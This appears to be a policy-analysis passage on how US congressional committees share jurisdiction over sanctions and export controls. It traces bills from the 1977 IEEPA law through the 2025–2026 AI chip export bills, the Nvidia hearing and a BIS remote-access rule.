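The International Relations Committee, as Foreign Affairs was then called, had taken over "trading with the enemy" from the House commerce committee in the 1974 reform, and a separate law on national emergencies required it to study section 5(b). Bingham's subcommittee held hearings and drafted H.R. 7738, which the full committee approved by voice vote on 20 June 1977. The bill limited section 5(b) to declared wars and created IEEPA for other emergencies, giving the president somewhat narrower powers and requiring more reporting to Congress.

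In the Senate, the same bill went to the Banking Committee, which reported it that October. That referral is probably Banking's best claim to jurisdiction over sanctions, because most sanctions now rest on IEEPA. The committee's jurisdiction over banks and export controls strengthens the claim, since sanctions mostly work by cutting off payments and trade.

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee also has a claim to sanctions, because Rule XXV gives it jurisdiction over relations with foreign nations generally and sanctions are a tool of foreign policy. It reported the Ukraine Freedom Support Act of 2014, which targeted Russia's arms and energy industries and could equally have gone to the Banking Committee.

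Two later laws show how the committees share the work. In 2009 the House passed H.R. 2194, an Iran bill from Foreign Affairs that mainly targeted companies selling petrol to Iran. Senate Banking reported its own bill, S. 2799. The 2010 law that combined them also required the Treasury to restrict foreign banks that dealt with Iran's Revolutionary Guards or with blacklisted Iranian banks. Such a bank could lose its accounts at American banks, which were its main means of making dollar payments. The final votes were 99 to 0 in the Senate and 408 to 8 in the House.

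The Russia sanctions of 2017 began as an addition to another Iran bill, S. 722, from the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. The leaders of that committee and the Banking Committee negotiated the addition, and the Senate adopted it 97 to 2. House leaders objected that the bill affected revenue, and the Constitution requires revenue bills to start in the House. The House therefore passed a new bill, H.R. 3364, by 419 to 3, and the Senate passed it 98 to 2.

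The 2017 law also requires the president to report to Congress before easing certain Russia sanctions and to state whether he intends a significant change in foreign policy. A Senate resolution to approve or reject the action goes to Foreign Relations if he says he does, and to Banking if he says he doesn't. This rule covers only those sanctions, and elsewhere the referral depends on how a bill is drafted.

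The House has a similar overlap. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Jurisdiction* includes enforcing "United Nations or other international sanctions" in its responsibilities. The committee's archived 2017 page, *Terrorism, Nonproliferation, and Trade*, excluded sanctions laws on individual countries from that subcommittee's work. The Financial Services Committee is involved when a sanction operates through banks. A draft amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee in June 2026 would have penalised foreign banks over dealings with Russia. It would also have required the Treasury to report on the energy companies Gazprom, Rosneft and Lukoil, but only to House Financial Services and Senate Banking.

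### The Russia and Iran law of 2026

On 18 September 2026 President Trump signed the Lindsey O. Graham Sanctioning Russia and Iran Act, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 5334 Signed into Law* (2026). Graham, a South Carolina Republican, had written the Russia bill with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. Graham died in July, a day after he announced a deal with the White House on the bill.

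On subject matter, at least three Senate committees had a claim to the law:

- Its sanctions on people and institutions that support Russia's defence and energy industries fall within the area that Banking and Foreign Relations share.
- It extends the Iran Sanctions Act of 1996 to 2031, and the 1996 law grew out of a bill by Alfonse D'Amato, who then chaired Banking.
- It allows tariffs on countries that buy most of Russia's oil or gas, or help Russia to evade sanctions, and tariffs belong to Finance.

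An earlier version, S. 1241, appears to have gone to Banking in April 2025, but the text that became law did not come out of any of these committees. It reached the Senate floor as amendment 6711 to a House tax bill on deductions for early childhood educators, according to the Congressional Record's *Text of Amendments*. The sponsors probably chose a House tax bill because putting the tariffs in a Senate bill would have raised the same constitutional objection as in 2017.

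The Senate passed the bill on 7 August by 86 votes to 11, according to Roll Call's *Long-stalled Russia sanctions bill passed by Senate* (2026). It had first rejected, by 64 votes to 32, an amendment from Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Wyden of Oregon to remove the tariffs. Wyden is the senior Democrat on the Finance Committee, which has the clearest claim to tariffs but had no formal control over that part of the bill.

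The House Rules Committee's *Foreign Affairs* lists the Senate amendment under Foreign Affairs. That reflects the bill's subject and doesn't show that the Foreign Affairs Committee worked on it. When the Senate returns a House bill with a new and different subject attached, the House normally holds it for a floor vote without sending it to a committee, as the U.S. House of Representatives manual explains. The House passed the bill on 16 September by 262 votes to 159, according to ABC News' *House passes Russia and Iran sanctions bill championed by Sen. Lindsey Graham* (2026).

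The House passed the Russia sanctions bill despite opposition from Democratic leaders (CBS News, *House passes Russia sanctions bill, overcoming opposition from Democratic leaders*, 2026). Gregory Meeks of New York, the ranking member of Foreign Affairs, had objected to the tariffs. He had sponsored a separate Russia bill that the House passed in June after supporters used a discharge petition, which lets a majority of the House force a vote on a bill even if its committee and the leadership have refused to move it.

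Committee jurisdiction thus had little effect on the final stages of the year's main sanctions law. The sponsors had a deal with the White House and a large majority in the Senate, so they did not need a committee vote. Sponsors of a sanctions bill with less support would find it much harder to reach the floor without one.

### Does the choice of committee change the policy?

The rules give both committees commercial responsibilities. Senate Banking handles export promotion as well as export controls, and House Foreign Affairs is meant to foster trade and "safeguard American business interests abroad". This gives some reason to doubt that a foreign affairs committee will put security first and a banking committee will put commerce first.

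In 1979 the House Foreign Affairs bill would have stopped the United States from setting conditions on the re-export of some technology once it had reached an allied country. Woodard reported that Richard Ichord, a Missouri Democrat who chaired an Armed Services subcommittee, called this "a loophole you could drive a truck through". Both that bill and the Senate Banking bill were meant to make exporting easier, and the strongest pressure for tighter controls came from members allied with Armed Services.

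The events of 2001 fit the expectation better. The Senate passed the Banking Committee's export bill over opposition led by Fred Thompson and Jon Kyl, who thought it too permissive. The House International Relations Committee made the House version generally more restrictive, and the House Armed Services Committee tightened it further the next year.

In 2018, however, the Banking Committee took a harder line on ZTE than the president did. Its ranking member, Sherrod Brown of Ohio, told the July 2019 hearing that security should be "paramount" in export decisions and kept separate from trade. Eric Hirschhorn, a former head of BIS, agreed that the government should not bargain over export controls along with "beef, chicken, soybeans, and the like".

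These cases are too few to rule out an effect of jurisdiction, and the bills differ in more than which committee wrote them. Still, the change within the Banking Committee between 2001 and 2018 was at least as large as the usual difference between the committees. China's rise as a technological rival probably explains more of that change than jurisdiction does.

### Should Congress move or merge the subjects?

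The simplest reform would move Senate jurisdiction over export controls to Foreign Relations. The foreign affairs committees would then handle export controls in both chambers, which should make it easier to negotiate a final bill. Foreign Relations already handles arms exports, and the line between a weapon and a dual-use product is often a matter of judgement. Export controls also work best when allies adopt them, as Brown and Hirschhorn both stressed, and diplomacy is the committee's main field.

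But this would separate export controls from CFIUS in the Senate just as the two have become more closely connected. Since 2018, the list of controlled technologies has partly determined which foreign investments need review. Senators on Banking can examine both systems together, while House members have to coordinate between two committees. The Senate would also have to decide whether to move BIS nominations, and a new committee would need time to build the same expertise.

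The House could instead bring the subjects together, either by returning export controls to Financial Services or by moving CFIUS to Foreign Affairs. This would remove one negotiation from bills like those of 2018, but it would also let a single chair hold up both subjects, as in the Senate. Even with the existing division, the House passed a combined bill in 2018, about four months after Royce introduced his.

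The Senate could modestly improve its handling of sanctions by writing down which committee handles what, as the 2017 law did for Russia. Senators could agree, for example, that bills aimed mainly at banks go to Banking and those aimed mainly at a government's conduct go to Foreign Relations. Many bills do both, so the leaders would still have to settle some cases individually.

The case for a larger change looks fairly weak, because little evidence suggests it would produce better policy and it would be politically difficult. Members who would lose influence over a subject usually have enough allies to resist. Bolling's plan failed largely for that reason, and the House's 1974 transfer of export controls was one of the few that survived.

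## How has the committee's authority shaped AI chip legislation?

The main AI chip bills of 2025 and 2026 would change how BIS controls exports, so in the Senate they fall under the Banking Committee's jurisdiction. The Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), for example, would add a section to ECRA. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced it on 30 April 2026, and the Senate referred it to the committee the same day.

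However, the bill's supporters have tried to pass it and other chip bills as parts of the NDAA, which the Armed Services Committee writes, instead of relying on the Banking Committee. The Banking Committee has therefore influenced these bills largely through a practice called committee clearance.

### How committee clearance works

Senators propose hundreds of amendments to the NDAA each year, many on subjects outside the Armed Services Committee's jurisdiction. The committee's leaders combine the amendments that both parties accept into a manager's package, which the Senate can adopt all at once. Before they include an amendment on export controls, they normally ask the chair and ranking member of the Banking Committee to agree. If either objects, they usually leave it out.

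A second round comes late in the year, when the leaders of the House and Senate Armed Services Committees negotiate the final bill. They would normally consult the leaders of Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs on export controls.

Most of this is custom, and no Senate rule requires the Banking Committee's consent to an export control amendment. Senate rules limit what the Armed Services Committee can propose as a committee. Rule XXV authorises committees to report bills on subjects within their jurisdiction, and Rule XV bars them from proposing amendments with significant material outside it. But neither rule stops an individual senator from offering an export control amendment on the floor.

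Armed Services leaders still have good reasons to ask, because they expect other chairs to respect their own jurisdiction and the defence bill needs broad support. The Senate also often adopts a manager's package by unanimous consent, so any senator, including an unhappy chair, can hold it up.

A chair's refusal is therefore a serious obstacle but not a veto. Clearance mostly happens in private, so it can be hard to tell whether a chair blocked a measure or it failed for another reason.

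### The GAIN AI Act in 2025

In the summer of 2025, Banks introduced his first major chip bill, the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act. It would have required chipmakers to give American buyers priority over buyers in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. According to the bill, demand for advanced AI chips "far exceeds the supply", and American firms were waiting "many months, if not longer" for them. In September, Roger Wicker of Mississippi, who chairs Armed Services, proposed adding the bill to the NDAA, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Key Senator Eyes Adding Export Control Sanctions Provisions to NDAA* (2025).

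The Senate passed the NDAA on 9 October by 77 to 20, with the GAIN AI Act in the manager's package. Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) described the package's amendments as noncontroversial, which suggests that neither leader of the Banking Committee had blocked the bill at this stage. Elizabeth Warren supported the bill, but Tim Scott's position is unclear.

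Bloomberg reported in November that White House officials were urging members of Congress to reject the bill. Nvidia also opposed it. But Microsoft and Amazon, which buy AI chips in very large numbers and would have gained from priority, supported it, according to the Wall Street Journal.

On 3 December 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, met President Trump and then met separately behind closed doors with Republicans on the Banking Committee, Fortune (2025) reported. He told reporters that day that he wanted American companies to have the first and best chips, but that requiring this by law would harm the United States. He also welcomed reports that lawmakers had dropped the bill from the NDAA, according to CNBC reporting cited in Webull's *Nvidia CEO Huang Blasts Proposed State AI Laws Moments After Trump Meeting*. The final NDAA, which Trump signed on 18 December according to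 AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, did not include the bill.

Warren accused Huang of lobbying to kill the bill. The meeting shows that Nvidia thought the committee's Republicans were worth persuading, but it probably did not decide the outcome, because reports of the bill's removal were already circulating that day. It is unclear whether Scott refused clearance for the final text. White House opposition alone may have been enough to stop the bill.

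Within days, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China in return for a 25% charge on the sales. The H200 was then Nvidia's second most advanced AI chip, according to Reuters' *Warren Wants Jensen Huang to Testify on H200 Sales to China* (2025). BIS published a rule for these exports in January 2026. Banks later said in his office's *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) that the rule contained the core principles of his bill. If so, he got part of what he wanted, but in a regulation that BIS can change without Congress's approval.

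### How the 2026 bills reached the defence bill

The AI OVERWATCH Act was Banks's next attempt. Its original cosponsors were Warren, Tom Cotton, Jeanne Shaheen, Pete Ricketts and Catherine Cortez Masto. Four of the six senators behind it sit on the Banking Committee, and Banks and Warren also sit on Armed Services, so they could work through either committee. Supporters paired it with the Chip Security Act, which covers smuggling, and the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment.

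Warren and other members of the Banking Committee asked for a markup of chip legislation on 11 June 2026, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026). A markup would have put each member's position on record and let the committee amend the bills. The chair normally decides whether to hold one, and Scott does not appear to have held one before the bills moved by another route.

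In mid-July all three bills were due to go into the manager's amendment to the Senate NDAA, according to a report that Banks reposted (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Tech*, 2026). The report took the decision as a sign of broad support among senior senators. On 14 July Banks announced that he had "secured" his bill's inclusion, which was somewhat premature because the Senate had not adopted the amendment. That same day, Democrats voted against starting debate on the defence bill because of its cost and their opposition to the war with Iran.

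Scott had still not publicly supported the chip bills. He may have cleared them privately, or the Armed Services leaders may have planned to settle the matter with him later. He first signalled his support on 3 December, according to Politico reporting cited in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His support matters more than an ordinary endorsement because the negotiators would normally want his agreement before putting the bills into the final law. Warren, the other Banking leader they would ask, had already cosponsored the AI OVERWATCH Act.

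The House bills went through the Foreign Affairs Committee, which had approved versions of all three by mid-July with significant bipartisan support. It approved the AI OVERWATCH Act in January. A 28 June draft amendment on chip security, submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026), would have required the government to consult outside experts on whether security mechanisms were workable and to report to Congress within 210 days. It is unclear whether the House adopted it.

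### What the three bills would do

The AI OVERWATCH Act would require BIS to refuse every licence to export the most powerful chips to a "country of concern", which means China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or another country that the secretary of state designates under the bill. BIS could still approve exports of less powerful chips to these countries, but only after notifying Congress.

The grouping depends mainly on a chip's total processing performance. BIS calculates this score by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second by the number of bits in each number it processes. The H200 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its score is about 15,832 (1,979 × 8). The April text would ban exports of chips that score 21,000 or more. The table applies that text to three Nvidia chips, using the company's published specifications.

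| Chip | Total processing performance | Could BIS license exports to China? |
|---|---|---|
| H20, designed for the Chinese market | 2,368 | Yes, after notifying Congress |
| H200 | 15,832 | Yes, after notifying Congress |
| B200, from the Blackwell generation | About 36,000 | No |

The bill would cover the H20 because of its fast memory, even though its score is below the limit. The limit would drop to 4,800 for chips that first went on sale after 1 January 2026, so Nvidia couldn't get around the ban by designing a new chip that scored just under 21,000.

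The April text set no end date for the ban, but it let BIS change the technical limits starting 24 months after the government sent Congress a strategy on AI competition with China. In July the reposted news report described the defence bill as cutting the ban from two years to 18 months. If the July version has the same structure, the ban would last at least 18 months and continue afterwards unless BIS relaxed the limits.

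For less powerful chips, BIS would have to send the licence application and proposed licence to two committees at least 30 days before approving it. They are Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs. The period rises to 60 days for notices sent between 10 July and 7 September, when Congress is usually away for much of the time. BIS would also have to certify, among other things, that:

- the buyer does not and will not support the country's military, intelligence or surveillance work
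- the export will not reduce the supply of chips to American buyers
- it will not harm the American lead in computing capacity

The Banking Committee's leaders currently have to request licensing records under ECRA. They would instead receive the most sensitive applications automatically, before a decision. The April text would not give the committees a vote on the licence. They could object in public or try to pass a law against the sale, but BIS could approve it after the 30 days. The House bill, as its sponsor Brian Mast introduced it, would have let Congress block a licence by joint resolution, much as it can with arms sales.

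The July version added a requirement for the Commerce Department to certify, before approving exports of less advanced chips, that the exports would not help unauthorised users reach the chips over a network. This addresses only part of the problem of remote access, because the licence requirement covers only buyers based in a country of concern or owned by a company based there. It would not cover a Malaysian company that bought chips for its own data centre and rented them to a Chinese AI developer.

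The Chip Security Act concerns chips that leave the United States legally and then go missing. It would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location, according to Rocco's *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*. Location checks could then reveal that someone had moved a chip sold to a data centre in Singapore to China. They cannot show who is using a chip remotely, so they would not solve the problem of rented computing power either.

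The MATCH Act targets China's ability to make its own chips. Advanced chip factories depend on machines from a small number of companies, including ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. American controls lose much of their effect if China can buy similar machines from allied countries. The bill would press those countries to restrict their sales as well.

### Would the bills help?

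Supporters argue that computing power is scarce and that the United States should not supply it to a military rival. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the AI OVERWATCH Act, argued that American firms should not have to wait behind customers in countries of concern. The bill would also turn much of the Trump administration's current policy into law. BIS can relax a regulation as part of a trade deal, as it did when it suspended the Affiliates Rule in November 2025, but only Congress could repeal a statutory ban.

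Opponents think blocking sales could be counterproductive. If Chinese companies can't buy American chips, they have more reason to buy from Huawei, which then has more money to improve its products. Nvidia also loses revenue it could spend on research. Huang argues that American companies should be able to sell older generations of chips abroad if the government allows it.

The disagreement is partly about whether China would slow its own chip programme if it could buy American chips. Under the April text, the government would study this question as part of an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy", but the ban would begin as soon as the bill became law, before the study was finished. Starting the ban first makes sense if a mistaken sale is harder to undo than a mistaken ban, which seems right for chips that a buyer could use for years.

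The argument about location checks is more practical. Nvidia said in 2025 that its chips should not contain back doors or "kill switches", because attackers could exploit them and foreign customers would lose trust in American products. A location check needs neither, but a poorly designed one could create security weaknesses or reveal customers' private information. Industry opposition to all three bills is significant, although the lobbying differs from bill to bill.

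Nvidia's lobbying continued in 2026. In a July statement published by the Senate Banking Committee, Warren criticised a private dinner between Huang and Republican senators and asked whether he was lobbying against the chip bills. Huang had declined to testify at the committee's AI hearing in June.

The White House's position is less clear than in 2025. As of mid-July, it had taken no public position on the three bills. On 3 December its spokesman Matthew Middleton said that America's most advanced chips must go to American innovators, "not Chinese shell companies". His statement is consistent with the proposed ban on Blackwell chips, but it does not show whether Trump would accept congressional review of H200 licences.

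### What the Huang hearing showed

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testified publicly on 3 December 2026 as the only witness at the Senate Banking Committee's hearing *Protecting America's AI Advantage*. Scott opened the hearing by citing reports of smuggling, intermediaries in other countries, and Chinese developers remotely using American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. He said the door to China "must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

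Huang told Scott, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He said this happens after computer manufacturers have bought Nvidia's chips and built them into systems for data centres and cloud companies. He also said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them to China.

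If Nvidia can't track its chips after the first sale, checking the first buyer isn't enough, which supports the case for location checks. Huang said the company had developed a system called Fleet Intelligence to verify the identity and location of chips, which makes it harder to argue that such checks are technically impossible. But he said some customers and countries might not accept it. A legal requirement would reduce that problem by making verification a condition of buying the chips, though it might drive some buyers to other suppliers.

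Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, asked about companies that rent computing power to others, including customers with possible links to China's military. Huang replied that the renters were not his customers and that knowing the end users was "a real problem". The AI OVERWATCH Act has the same problem, because BIS would have to certify facts about end users that even the chip's manufacturer may not know.

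Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, called Huang's case for selling older chips to China "totally unacceptable". Her objection goes beyond the bill, which would still let BIS license the H200. Huang told her that Nvidia was still investigating companies linked to Megaspeed, including some it had learned about from recent news reports.

The hearing did not establish how many chips had reached China or whether anyone at Nvidia had knowingly helped. A Justice Department official said the same day that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company. The testimony is better evidence of gaps in the current system than of lawbreaking by Nvidia.

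### What BIS can do without Congress

BIS can change export controls without these bills. ECRA lets it add products to the control list, require licences for particular uses and change how it judges applications. The law also exempts BIS from the usual requirement to seek public comment before issuing a rule, so the bureau can act quickly.

In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used these powers to regulate remote access to AI chips. Its rule requires a licence for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. The rule took effect on 19 November. Until then, Chinese developers could use Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them.

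The rule covers the hypothetical Malaysian data centre that the AI OVERWATCH Act would miss, at least if enough of its computing power goes to Chinese customers. The rule could have a large effect. The Chinese AI company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited by the Business Times.

The Banking Committee's authority over legislation does not let it set the pace of policy. BIS issued its rule while the chip bills were still waiting to be added to the defence bill. A later administration, or this one after another trade deal, could withdraw the rule just as quickly.

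### The defence bill and the next chair

By mid-October 2026 the full House had passed its version of the fiscal 2027 NDAA, but the Senate's had only cleared the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). On 3 December Congress was still considering whether to include stricter chip controls in the final bill, and lawmakers were seeking Trump's approval, according to the Washington Sun. If Congress leaves the three bills out of the NDAA and doesn't pass them separately, they will expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and supporters will have to reintroduce them.

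Elizabeth Warren is due to become chair of the Banking Committee, according to Politico's reporting in Political Wire's *Elizabeth Warren Gears Up to Take On Wall Street* (2026). Democrats won control of both chambers in November, and the majority party chooses committee chairs mostly by seniority, according to Jenner & Block's *Democrats Flip the Senate*.

As chair, Warren could schedule the markup she asked for in June. She would also have a say in whether chip measures go into next year's defence bill, though the committee's senior Republican normally would too. Trump could still veto a separate chip bill, so she would need Republican support to make it law.
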